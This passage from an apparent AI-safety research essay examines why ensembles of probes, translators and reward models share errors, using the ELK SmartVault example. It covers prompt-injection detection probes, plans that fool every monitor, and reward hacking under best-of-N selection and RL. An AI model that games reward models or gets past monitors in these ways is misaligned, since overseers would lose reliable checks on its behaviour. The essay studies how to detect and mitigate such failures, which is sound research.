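To deal with confident mistakes, Christiano and colleagues would train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong. The critic can leave people unsure about many cases, as long as they can still label enough others with great confidence. They expect such criticism to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict both what will happen and what people will believe.

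Experiments with language models as judges suggest that a critic may share the mistake it is supposed to catch. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models against other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family 71 percent correct and a model from another family 67 percent, although the first scored 41 percent and the second 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A critic has an easier job than these judges because it only has to raise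 a doubt, but it still has to notice the error.

Learning from fewer labels would also help. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, people can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. But some ways of learning from fewer labels may favour the human simulator. For instance, a reporter that shares weights with the predictor could reuse the predictor's model of how people think.

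Christiano and colleagues' last suggestion is to recheck only the most influential labels. If a few wrong labels cause training to produce the human simulator instead of the direct translator, those labels should have an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers where the two differ. People could compute each label's effect on those answers, then discard the most influential labels or relabel them more carefully. This requires knowing some states where the two reporters differ. States on which an ensemble's members disagree are natural candidates, but if every member has learned the same mistake, there may be no such states.

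These remedies remove an advantage of the human simulator but don't give the direct translator one, since both fit perfect labels equally well. Christiano and colleagues expect that a training method that favours the direct translator when labels are perfect would still favour it when a few are wrong.

### Five kinds of probe with the same wrong answer

Even when the labels are correct, ensemble members can all favor the same easy feature, as the plain ensembles on Waterbirds did. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested five probe architectures that might have avoided this. The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. Two probes were linear. One read the last token of the user's message, and the other read an average over the last 16 tokens. The other three were small neural networks that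 processed every token and combined the results using a plain average, learned attention weights or maximums.

When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the linear probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.998. David and colleagues then trained each architecture on 28 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 29. Seven of the datasets contained both kinds of prompt, so the AUROC could be calculated for them. The best architecture averaged 0.918 on these and the linear probe 0.814. Four of the 29 datasets show how differently the probes' errors can overlap:

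| Dataset left out of training | Linear, last token | Linear, last 16 tokens | Network, average | Network, attention | Network, maximums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen-MT: harmless tool use over several turns | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| xLAM: harmless tool use | 7.3% | 22.2% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| InjecAgent: malicious instructions in tool calls | 100.0% | 90.2% | 35.8% | 56.1% | 6.6% |
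| BIPIA: mostly malicious instructions in emails, code and tables | 40.4% | 55.5% | 32.9% | 36.7% | 58.5% |

The figures are the share of prompts each probe classified correctly. On APIGen-MT, the five shares add up to 6.2 percent, so on at least 93.8 percent of prompts all five probes wrongly chose the malicious label. An alarm based on disagreement would not have gone off for those prompts. On xLAM, which also contains harmless tool use, two of the networks disagreed on at least 99.7 percent of prompts, so the alarm would have gone off almost every time. David and colleagues report each probe's accuracy separately, so the share of BIPIA prompts that all five probes got wrong could be anywhere from zero to 41.5 percent.

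They attribute these failures to surface features that change along with the user's intent from one dataset to another, so a probe trained on such data learns a mixture of the two. Different architectures can learn different mixtures, which would explain the split on xLAM, but they all learn from the same data. The answers also depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5, and David and colleagues describe APIGen-MT as an extreme case of scores drifting on unfamiliar data. Someone with labels from the new dataset could adjust the threshold, but the vault's owner has no labels for well-hidden thefts.

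The remedy is to find training data in which the easy feature and the concept don't always occur together, as DivDis and D-BAT also require. Leaving a whole dataset out of training and testing on it at least exposes some shared failures in advance. The vault's owner could likewise leave out one kind of clumsy tampering at a time and count how often every member misses it. Testing on random examples from the datasets used in training, as in the 0.998 result, would not reveal these failures.

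### Facts the members cannot read

If the predictor's state is identical in two worlds, each translator gives the same answer in both. The predictor might predict that the camera will show a recording without computing what happens to the diamond. Its state would then contain evidence of tampering but not the answer to the owner's question. Translators that guess from the predicted footage would all answer "yes".

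Gillis and colleagues discuss a similar problem in image classifiers called feature collapse, where a network gives unfamiliar images nearly the same activations as familiar ones. Classifiers attached to those activations can't recover the difference, however diverse they are. In one comparison, they attached 32 linear classifiers to a small network with 82 percent accuracy, then to a stronger one with 93.5 percent. The AUROC for detecting very different images from the classifiers' disagreement rose from 0.697 to 0.845. Pushing the classifiers' weights apart had much less effect, changing the AUROC from 0.697 to 0.685 on the small network and from 0.845 to 0.869 on the stronger one. For a vault owner, this suggests improving the translators' input before adding more translators.

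The predictor can also represent the fact in a form the translators can't read. Suppose it records that the diamond is present by giving two activations the same value, either both 0 or both 1. No linear probe can compute whether the two activations match. If another activation stores whether the camera shows the diamond, standard linear probes trained on the same states with accurate cameras will all use that activation instead. A nonlinear probe could detect the match, but a more flexible class of probes also includes more spurious translators.

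Which tokens a translator reads can matter more than how it processes them. David and colleagues found that a typo rotates the activation vector at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect falls below 15 percent of its original size within about ten tokens. They added about three typos to each prompt and set the threshold so that 1 percent of harmless prompts raised an alarm. The linear probe on the last token caught 85.4 percent of malicious prompts, down from 97.4 percent without the typos. A neural network reading the same token lost 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the linear probe. The three networks that read the whole message lost at most half a point.

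Reading the whole message was sometimes worse. When David and colleagues misspelled every second word, the network that took a plain average lost 16.8 points, while the linear probe lost only 6.9. For the smaller errors, the most effective fix was to add a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the activation at the end of the suffix, where the typos had little influence. This reduced the loss to 0.6 points. Members that read different positions, layers or random subsets of activations are therefore less exposed to a single disturbance. These changes don't help if the predictor never represented the fact.

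### Confident answers where the concept gives none

Members can also agree on a question that has no settled answer. When the thief swaps the diamond's atoms one by one, every member that has learned to look for a diamond on the pedestal will output "yes". Their agreement shows only that they extended the concept in the same way, and people might extend it differently. The truth probes described earlier were similarly confident about political claims with no factual answer.

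Ambiguity is common even in ordinary test questions. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, judged 33 percent of a random sample of yes-or-no questions to be ambiguous. They had a model write three interpretations of each question, used a single model to answer all three, and took a majority vote. For LLaMA models, these votes scored on average 11.1 percentage points above the best of the three individual interpretations, while votes among three different LLaMA models scored 10.5 points below the best model. With GPT models, votes among interpretations scored 1.4 points below the best interpretation, and votes among models scored 3.7 points below the best model.

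Despite those gains, voting across interpretations beat asking the original question directly in only 9 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, partly because some models did very badly on the rewritten questions. Rosales and Miret also measured only accuracy, not whether differing answers show which questions are ambiguous.

An owner could still use the idea to check the concept by asking more precise versions of the question. One version would ask whether the original atoms are on the pedestal, and another whether an object with the same appearance and market value is there. If the answers differ, someone has to decide which question matters. This check works only if the translator can answer both questions correctly. A human simulator would answer "yes" to both if the human it simulates believes nobody touched the diamond. The owner could also label known border cases "undefined"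 and train the translators to recognise them, but a new border case might not resemble the old ones.

### Members that converge as models grow

Disagreement can also disappear even though no member has learned more about the question. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains how this happens when each member is itself an ensemble. Suppose half of all training runs produce a network that gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, and the other half produce one that gives it 0.05. Two single networks will often disagree strongly. But members that each average a thousand such networks will all output about 0.5.

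The uncertainty has moved inside the members. Kirsch splits the total into two parts:

$$I_{\text{all networks}} = I_{\text{between ensembles}} + I_{\text{within ensembles}},$$

where each $I$ is a mutual information. In the example, the total is 0.71 bits. As each ensemble grows, the part between ensembles approaches zero and the part within them approaches 0.71 bits, so comparing the ensembles' averages would reveal almost none of it.

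Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may behave like an ensemble, because it averages over many internal units. A large translator might contain 80 components that follow *c* and 20 that follow *d*. When the camera is hacked, every such translator would give "yes" a probability of about 0.8, so an ensemble of them would show no disagreement. The drop from near-certainty on ordinary states might still be a warning sign, unless training had pushed the outputs towards certainty.

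Kirsch's experiments fit this idea but do not prove it. In one, Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups, averaged each group's predictions and compared the averages. Larger groups disagreed less with each other on unfamiliar images, and their disagreement was slightly worse at detecting those images. In another, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks to read handwritten digits. Making the networks wider reduced disagreement on both familiar and unfamiliar images while accuracy stayed about the same, but disagreement became slightly better at separating the two kinds of image. Lower disagreement therefore need not mean a worse detector, but an owner who kept a smaller model's threshold could miss more breakdowns.

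Some of the hidden disagreement may be recoverable. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide digit classifier by selecting different subsets of its weights, keeping each subset accurate on the training data. Their disagreement was close to that of ten separately trained wide networks. But the overall uncertainty of their averaged prediction was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's uncertainty. Kirsch also extracted ensembles from large image models by removing a step that averages over different parts of the image, with mixed results. The equivalent for a concept translator would be to compare its internal components as well as its final answers.

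### Correlated errors across language models

Separately developed language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. Each question in the first set had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60 percent of the time. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Two models with no publicly known connection chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

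More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for the first set, two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74 percent. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since accurate models would then agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

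On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so the useful measure is how often models are wrong on the same question. A standard measure, which Goel and colleagues build on, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{o-e}{1-e},$$

where $o$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $e$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two models with 90 percent accuracy, $e$ is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. In the earlier example, where half of each member's errors had a common cause, $o$ is about 0.905 and $\kappa$ is 0.47, the same as the correlation. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to account for probabilities and different wrong answers, and found that the mistakes of language models become more similar as the models become more capable.

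Even so, the models in a large group rarely all fail on the same question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it tested missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, or about 1.3 percent. Each of those questions had nine wrong options, and sometimes all 37 models chose the same wrong option.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows why correlated errors are worse for voting than for an alarm triggered by any disagreement. Models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so in about 90 percent of the cases where the vote failed, some model had the right answer and the alarm would have sounded. That figure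 includes lucky guesses by weak models, and such a sensitive alarm would also sound on many questions where the vote was right.

### Members built from different data, layers or base models

Building members in different ways could reduce the overlap in their errors, which can help more than adding members of the same kind. With a correlation of 0.3, the average of five members has 44 percent of a single member's variance. With the earlier correlation of 0.47, no number of members can bring the variance that low.

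Training members independently is not enough, because some states may be difficult for every member built by the same method. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a member built by a given method is wrong on state $x$. Two such members are both wrong with probability

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

This is higher than for independent errors unless every state is equally difficult. With two different methods, $A$ and $B$, the variance becomes the covariance of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, which can be negative if states that are difficult for one method are easy for the other. Rosales and Miret cite a similar 1989 result by Littlewood and Miller that deliberately different design methods can produce negatively correlated failures, while independent development alone does not on average. For example, if each method always fails on its own difficult 10 percent of states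 and nowhere else, two members built by the same method fail together on 10 percent of states, while two built by methods with no difficult states in common never fail together.

Using a different company's model does not guarantee that kind of difference. In Kim and colleagues' larger set, models of average accuracy that shared neither a company nor a base architecture still chose the same wrong answer about 40 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Sharing both added about 14 percentage points. Using different base models also creates a problem in the SmartVault, because a second predictor may lack information about the trick that the first one has found, so a translator reading its state might have nothing to report.

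Varying the architecture or reading position helped David and colleagues' probes in some cases. On InjecAgent, the linear probe on the last token caught every malicious prompt while the probe based on maximums missed 93.4 percent, so an ensemble of the two would have raised an alarm on most of them. On APIGen-MT, the same variety was almost useless. In the vault, members with different architectures would still share any mistake in the labels, and for members that read different layers, the camera bit could still be the easiest thing to learn. Labels from physical inspections don't depend on what the camera shows, so they would do more to change which thefts are difficult.

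People can measure the overlap only on states where they know the truth. The owner could stage thefts behind hacked cameras in a second vault, keep them out of the training data and count how many fool every member. If none of 300 independently staged thefts fooled every member, the owner could be 95 percent confident that the rate of shared failure was below 1 percent for thefts of that kind. The estimate would not cover methods nobody thought to stage, including any that a search for highly rated plans might find.

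## When plans are chosen by the ensemble's answers

An ensemble can fail far less often on staged thefts than on the plans that the SmartVault's search selects. If every translator rates some rare kind of theft too highly, the search can select that kind far more often than it occurs among ordinary plans.

### Ten shared failures in a million plans

Suppose one plan in 100,000 leads to a shared failure, in which the diamond is gone and every member answers "safe". An owner who tested 10,000 random plans would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no such failure. A search over a million plans would include about ten plans that fail this way, and the chance that it includes none is 1 in 22,000.

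Choosing the best-rated plan can then favour those ten. Most safe plans leave some chance that a robber succeeds, so accurate translators rate them slightly below the top. A plan that fully controls the camera can produce footage that leaves no doubt, and members that rely on the footage will give it the top rating. If all ten shared failures get the top rating but only five safe plans do, an owner who picks at random among these fifteen will choose a plan that ends in theft two times in three, about 67,000 times the rate among ordinary plans.

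Training can have the same effect without a list of plans. If developers train an AI system on the ensemble's ratings, each update makes highly rated behaviour more likely, including behaviour that the ensemble overrates.

How quickly the danger grows with the size of the search depends on what the errors look like. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, studied groups of models that score a language model's responses. Let $K$ be the number of candidates and $v$ the variance of the error in the members' average score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average score of the chosen candidate exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

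$$\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

apart from any constant offset. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises this limit only from 3.7 to 5.3 standard deviations.

Errors from hidden thefts don't follow a bell curve, so the formula can greatly underestimate the largest one. Suppose the correct rating is 1 for a safe diamond and 0 for a missing one, and the ensemble is exactly right except on one plan in 100,000, where it outputs 1 instead of 0. The standard deviation of the error is about 0.003, so the formula would put the largest error among a million plans at about 0.017, when it is almost certainly 1. Afrin and Shihab likewise caution that knowing the variance is not enough to justify their bound.

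### Mean, minimum and a penalty for disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the ratings $R_1, \dots, R_k$ that $k$ members give to one candidate. These are the mean $\bar R$, the minimum $\min_i R_i$, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$\bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2,$$

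where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies them to four plans that five translators have rated from 0 to 10, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Plan | Ratings | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plan, diamond safe | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Repainted vault, diamond safe | 9, 9, 9, 8, 7 | 8.4 | 7 | 8.1 |
| Theft that one member detects | 10, 10, 10, 10, 3 | 8.6 | 3 | 4.7 |
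| Theft that fools every member | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10.0 | 10 | 10.0 |

If the search finds only the first three plans, the mean selects the theft that one member detects, while the minimum and the penalty avoid it. The minimum is a graded version of the one-dissenter rule, and it too needs only one member that does not overrate the plan. If the search also finds the fourth plan, all three rules select it.

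Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\right).$$

One can imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the lowest ratings but incurs a penalty set by $\beta$. As the penalty grows from very low to very high, the result moves from the minimum rating to the mean. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. Choosing a rule therefore means assuming how wrong the ratings might be.

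The penalty can also push a score too low. With $\lambda = 1$, the theft that one member detects would score 0.8, although no member rated it below 3. Hahami and colleagues add that a variance estimated from only five members is typically off by about 71 percent. Using the minimum has the same weakness as the one-dissenter rule, because one badly trained member can cause good plans to be rejected.

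Conservative rules can greatly reduce the number of thefts that get through, but the remaining ones are harder to notice. Suppose the plans tied for the best mean rating include 90 disputed thefts, ten thefts that no member objects to, and ten safe plans. A random choice among them is a theft 91 percent of the time. Rejecting the disputed plans lowers this to 50 percent, but leaves only the thefts that the whole ensemble missed.

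No other way of combining the ratings would solve this. Afrin and Shihab prove it by supposing that a plan's true quality is lower by some amount and every member's error is higher by the same amount. Every rating stays the same, so any rule that uses only the ratings gives the same result in both cases. The owner needs outside evidence, such as an inspection. Afrin and Shihab also show how to use outside checks to calculate a limit on the possible error. In their test on mathematics problems, with 80 pairs of solutions, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

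### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

The largest body of related evidence comes from reward models, which predict how much people will like a language model's response. Developers usually train them on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. They then use the scores to choose among many responses or to train the language model. Over-optimisation occurs when the scores keep rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

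Two early studies from 2023 shaped the debate, using models that are small by current standards. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled the training data for much smaller reward models, which they combined in ensembles of five whose members differed only in random seed. They used the ensembles to select the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved the final quality by up to about 30 percent when the labels were correct and up to about 75 percent when 25 percent of them were wrong. With the wrong labels included, selecting responses by the ensemble's mean score still led to over-optimisation, but using the minimum score or penalising disagreement did not.

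When Coste and colleagues trained the language model on the scores instead, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger to do the same, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, disagreement also followed the pattern in the table. The variance among members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value during training on the mean, but rose by only about 20 percent with the disagreement penalty.

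Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the reward models' accuracies differed by only about a percentage point. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

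The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries, then measured how often a still larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one. It did so 85.3 percent of the time for single reward models, 87.3 percent for the mean of five models with the same pretraining seed, and 90.0 percent for the mean of five with different pretraining seeds. In this test, using the minimum score instead of the mean did slightly worse, at 88.3 percent for the five with different pretraining seeds.

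Even in the varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the summaries' length, and training for factual accuracy made them short and vague, with fewer numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the responses far from the labelled data, to a region where every reward model extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

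### What later experiments add

Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). But the models in an ensemble can have little independence. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, averaging four models reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would.

They also compared six ways of using five scoring models to choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems. The mean chose a correct solution for 10.0 percent of the problems, the minimum and the disagreement penalty for 10.8 percent, and the best single model for 7.5 percent. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for about 37 percent of the problems. None of the rules was clearly better or worse than the mean. This was one task with a weak solver, so the result doesn't overturn Coste and colleagues' finding, but it gives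 no reason to expect much from a better formula for combining the scores.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training language models more conservatively on fixed data can make them exploit reward models more when training later continues on new responses.

### Predicting approval and reporting facts

Reward models and translators both learn from labels that don't determine how they behave on other inputs, and both may then have to judge inputs selected for high scores. The reward model experiments are therefore good evidence that this selection favours inputs on which an ensemble's translators make the same errors, and that translators with different origins share fewer errors.

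The reward-model results are weaker evidence about hidden thefts. A reward model is meant to predict human approval, so a perfect human simulator would be an excellent reward model, but a translator that simulates a human has failed in the way the owner wants to detect. Coste and colleagues' large reward model could also label any response, however strange, whereas people watching the footage cannot label a well-hidden theft.

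One difference favours translators. A reward model sees only the response, but a translator reads the predictor's internal state, which may record the tampering.

The search also affects what the translators read only indirectly, because it chooses actions and the predictor computes the state. That protection weakens if developers train the predictor itself on the translators' answers, which can change how it represents things. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that simple probes on a language model's activations became unreliable as training made its responses longer.

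### Searching less

The simplest remedy is to consider fewer plans. With one shared failure per 100,000 plans, a search over 1,000 random plans has only a 1 percent chance of including one. But the owner then misses good plans that a longer search would have found.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, 2025) proves that choosing the top-scoring candidate leads to reward hacking when the number of candidates is large. It presents a more cautious selection method whose performance does not worsen as that number grows. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that this method makes a candidate's chance of selection rise only linearly with its score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead tunes how strongly selection favors high scores, and reports better results than always taking the top candidate.

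In the vault, the owner could pick at random from the best-rated 1 percent of a million plans. Even if all ten shared failures are among those 10,000 plans, the chance of choosing one is 1 in 1,000, compared with two in three in the earlier example. In general, this method makes failure at most 100 times as likely as it is among ordinary plans. This limit is reassuring only if ordinary plans very rarely fail and a typical plan from the top 1 percent is good enough.

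### Relabelling what the search selects

Developers can also collect new labels on whatever the search or training now favours, then retrain. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds, again using a large reward model instead of people to provide the labels. In each round, they labelled responses from the latest language model, trained a new reward model on those labels, and then trained the language model on the new reward model's scores. Over-optimisation shrank, but the gains faded after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

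Keeping the labels from every round and restarting the language model from its original version each time worked best. Language models that had already learned to exploit a reward model were hard to repair. When the reward models were small, averaging those from all rounds was no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, both the average and the minimum worked almost as well as keeping all the labels.

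For the SmartVault, the new labels would have to come from physical checks. Checking the top-rated plans found by search would reveal shared failures much more often than checking random plans. In the earlier example, two of every three top-rated plans are shared failures, compared with one in every 100,000 random plans.

Disagreement can also guide which examples to label, as in DivDis. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find responses that one reward model rated highly and another rated poorly. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but among the responses found this way, greater disagreement indicated lower quality (−0.70). They added about 1,000 of these responses to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers. A language model trained with the new reward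 model then kept improving for two to three times as many steps.

After two rounds, the method no longer found such responses. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a bad response that every reward model rates highly, so the models may still share failures that the search did not find.

Retraining can also shift the problem to a different kind of plan. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models on programming tasks with tests that a wrong program could pass. When they changed the tests, the models shifted to whichever ways of passing without being correct still earned a reward. So after each retraining, the vault's owner would have to check the plans the search now prefers, as well as the kind of theft the last labels ruled out.
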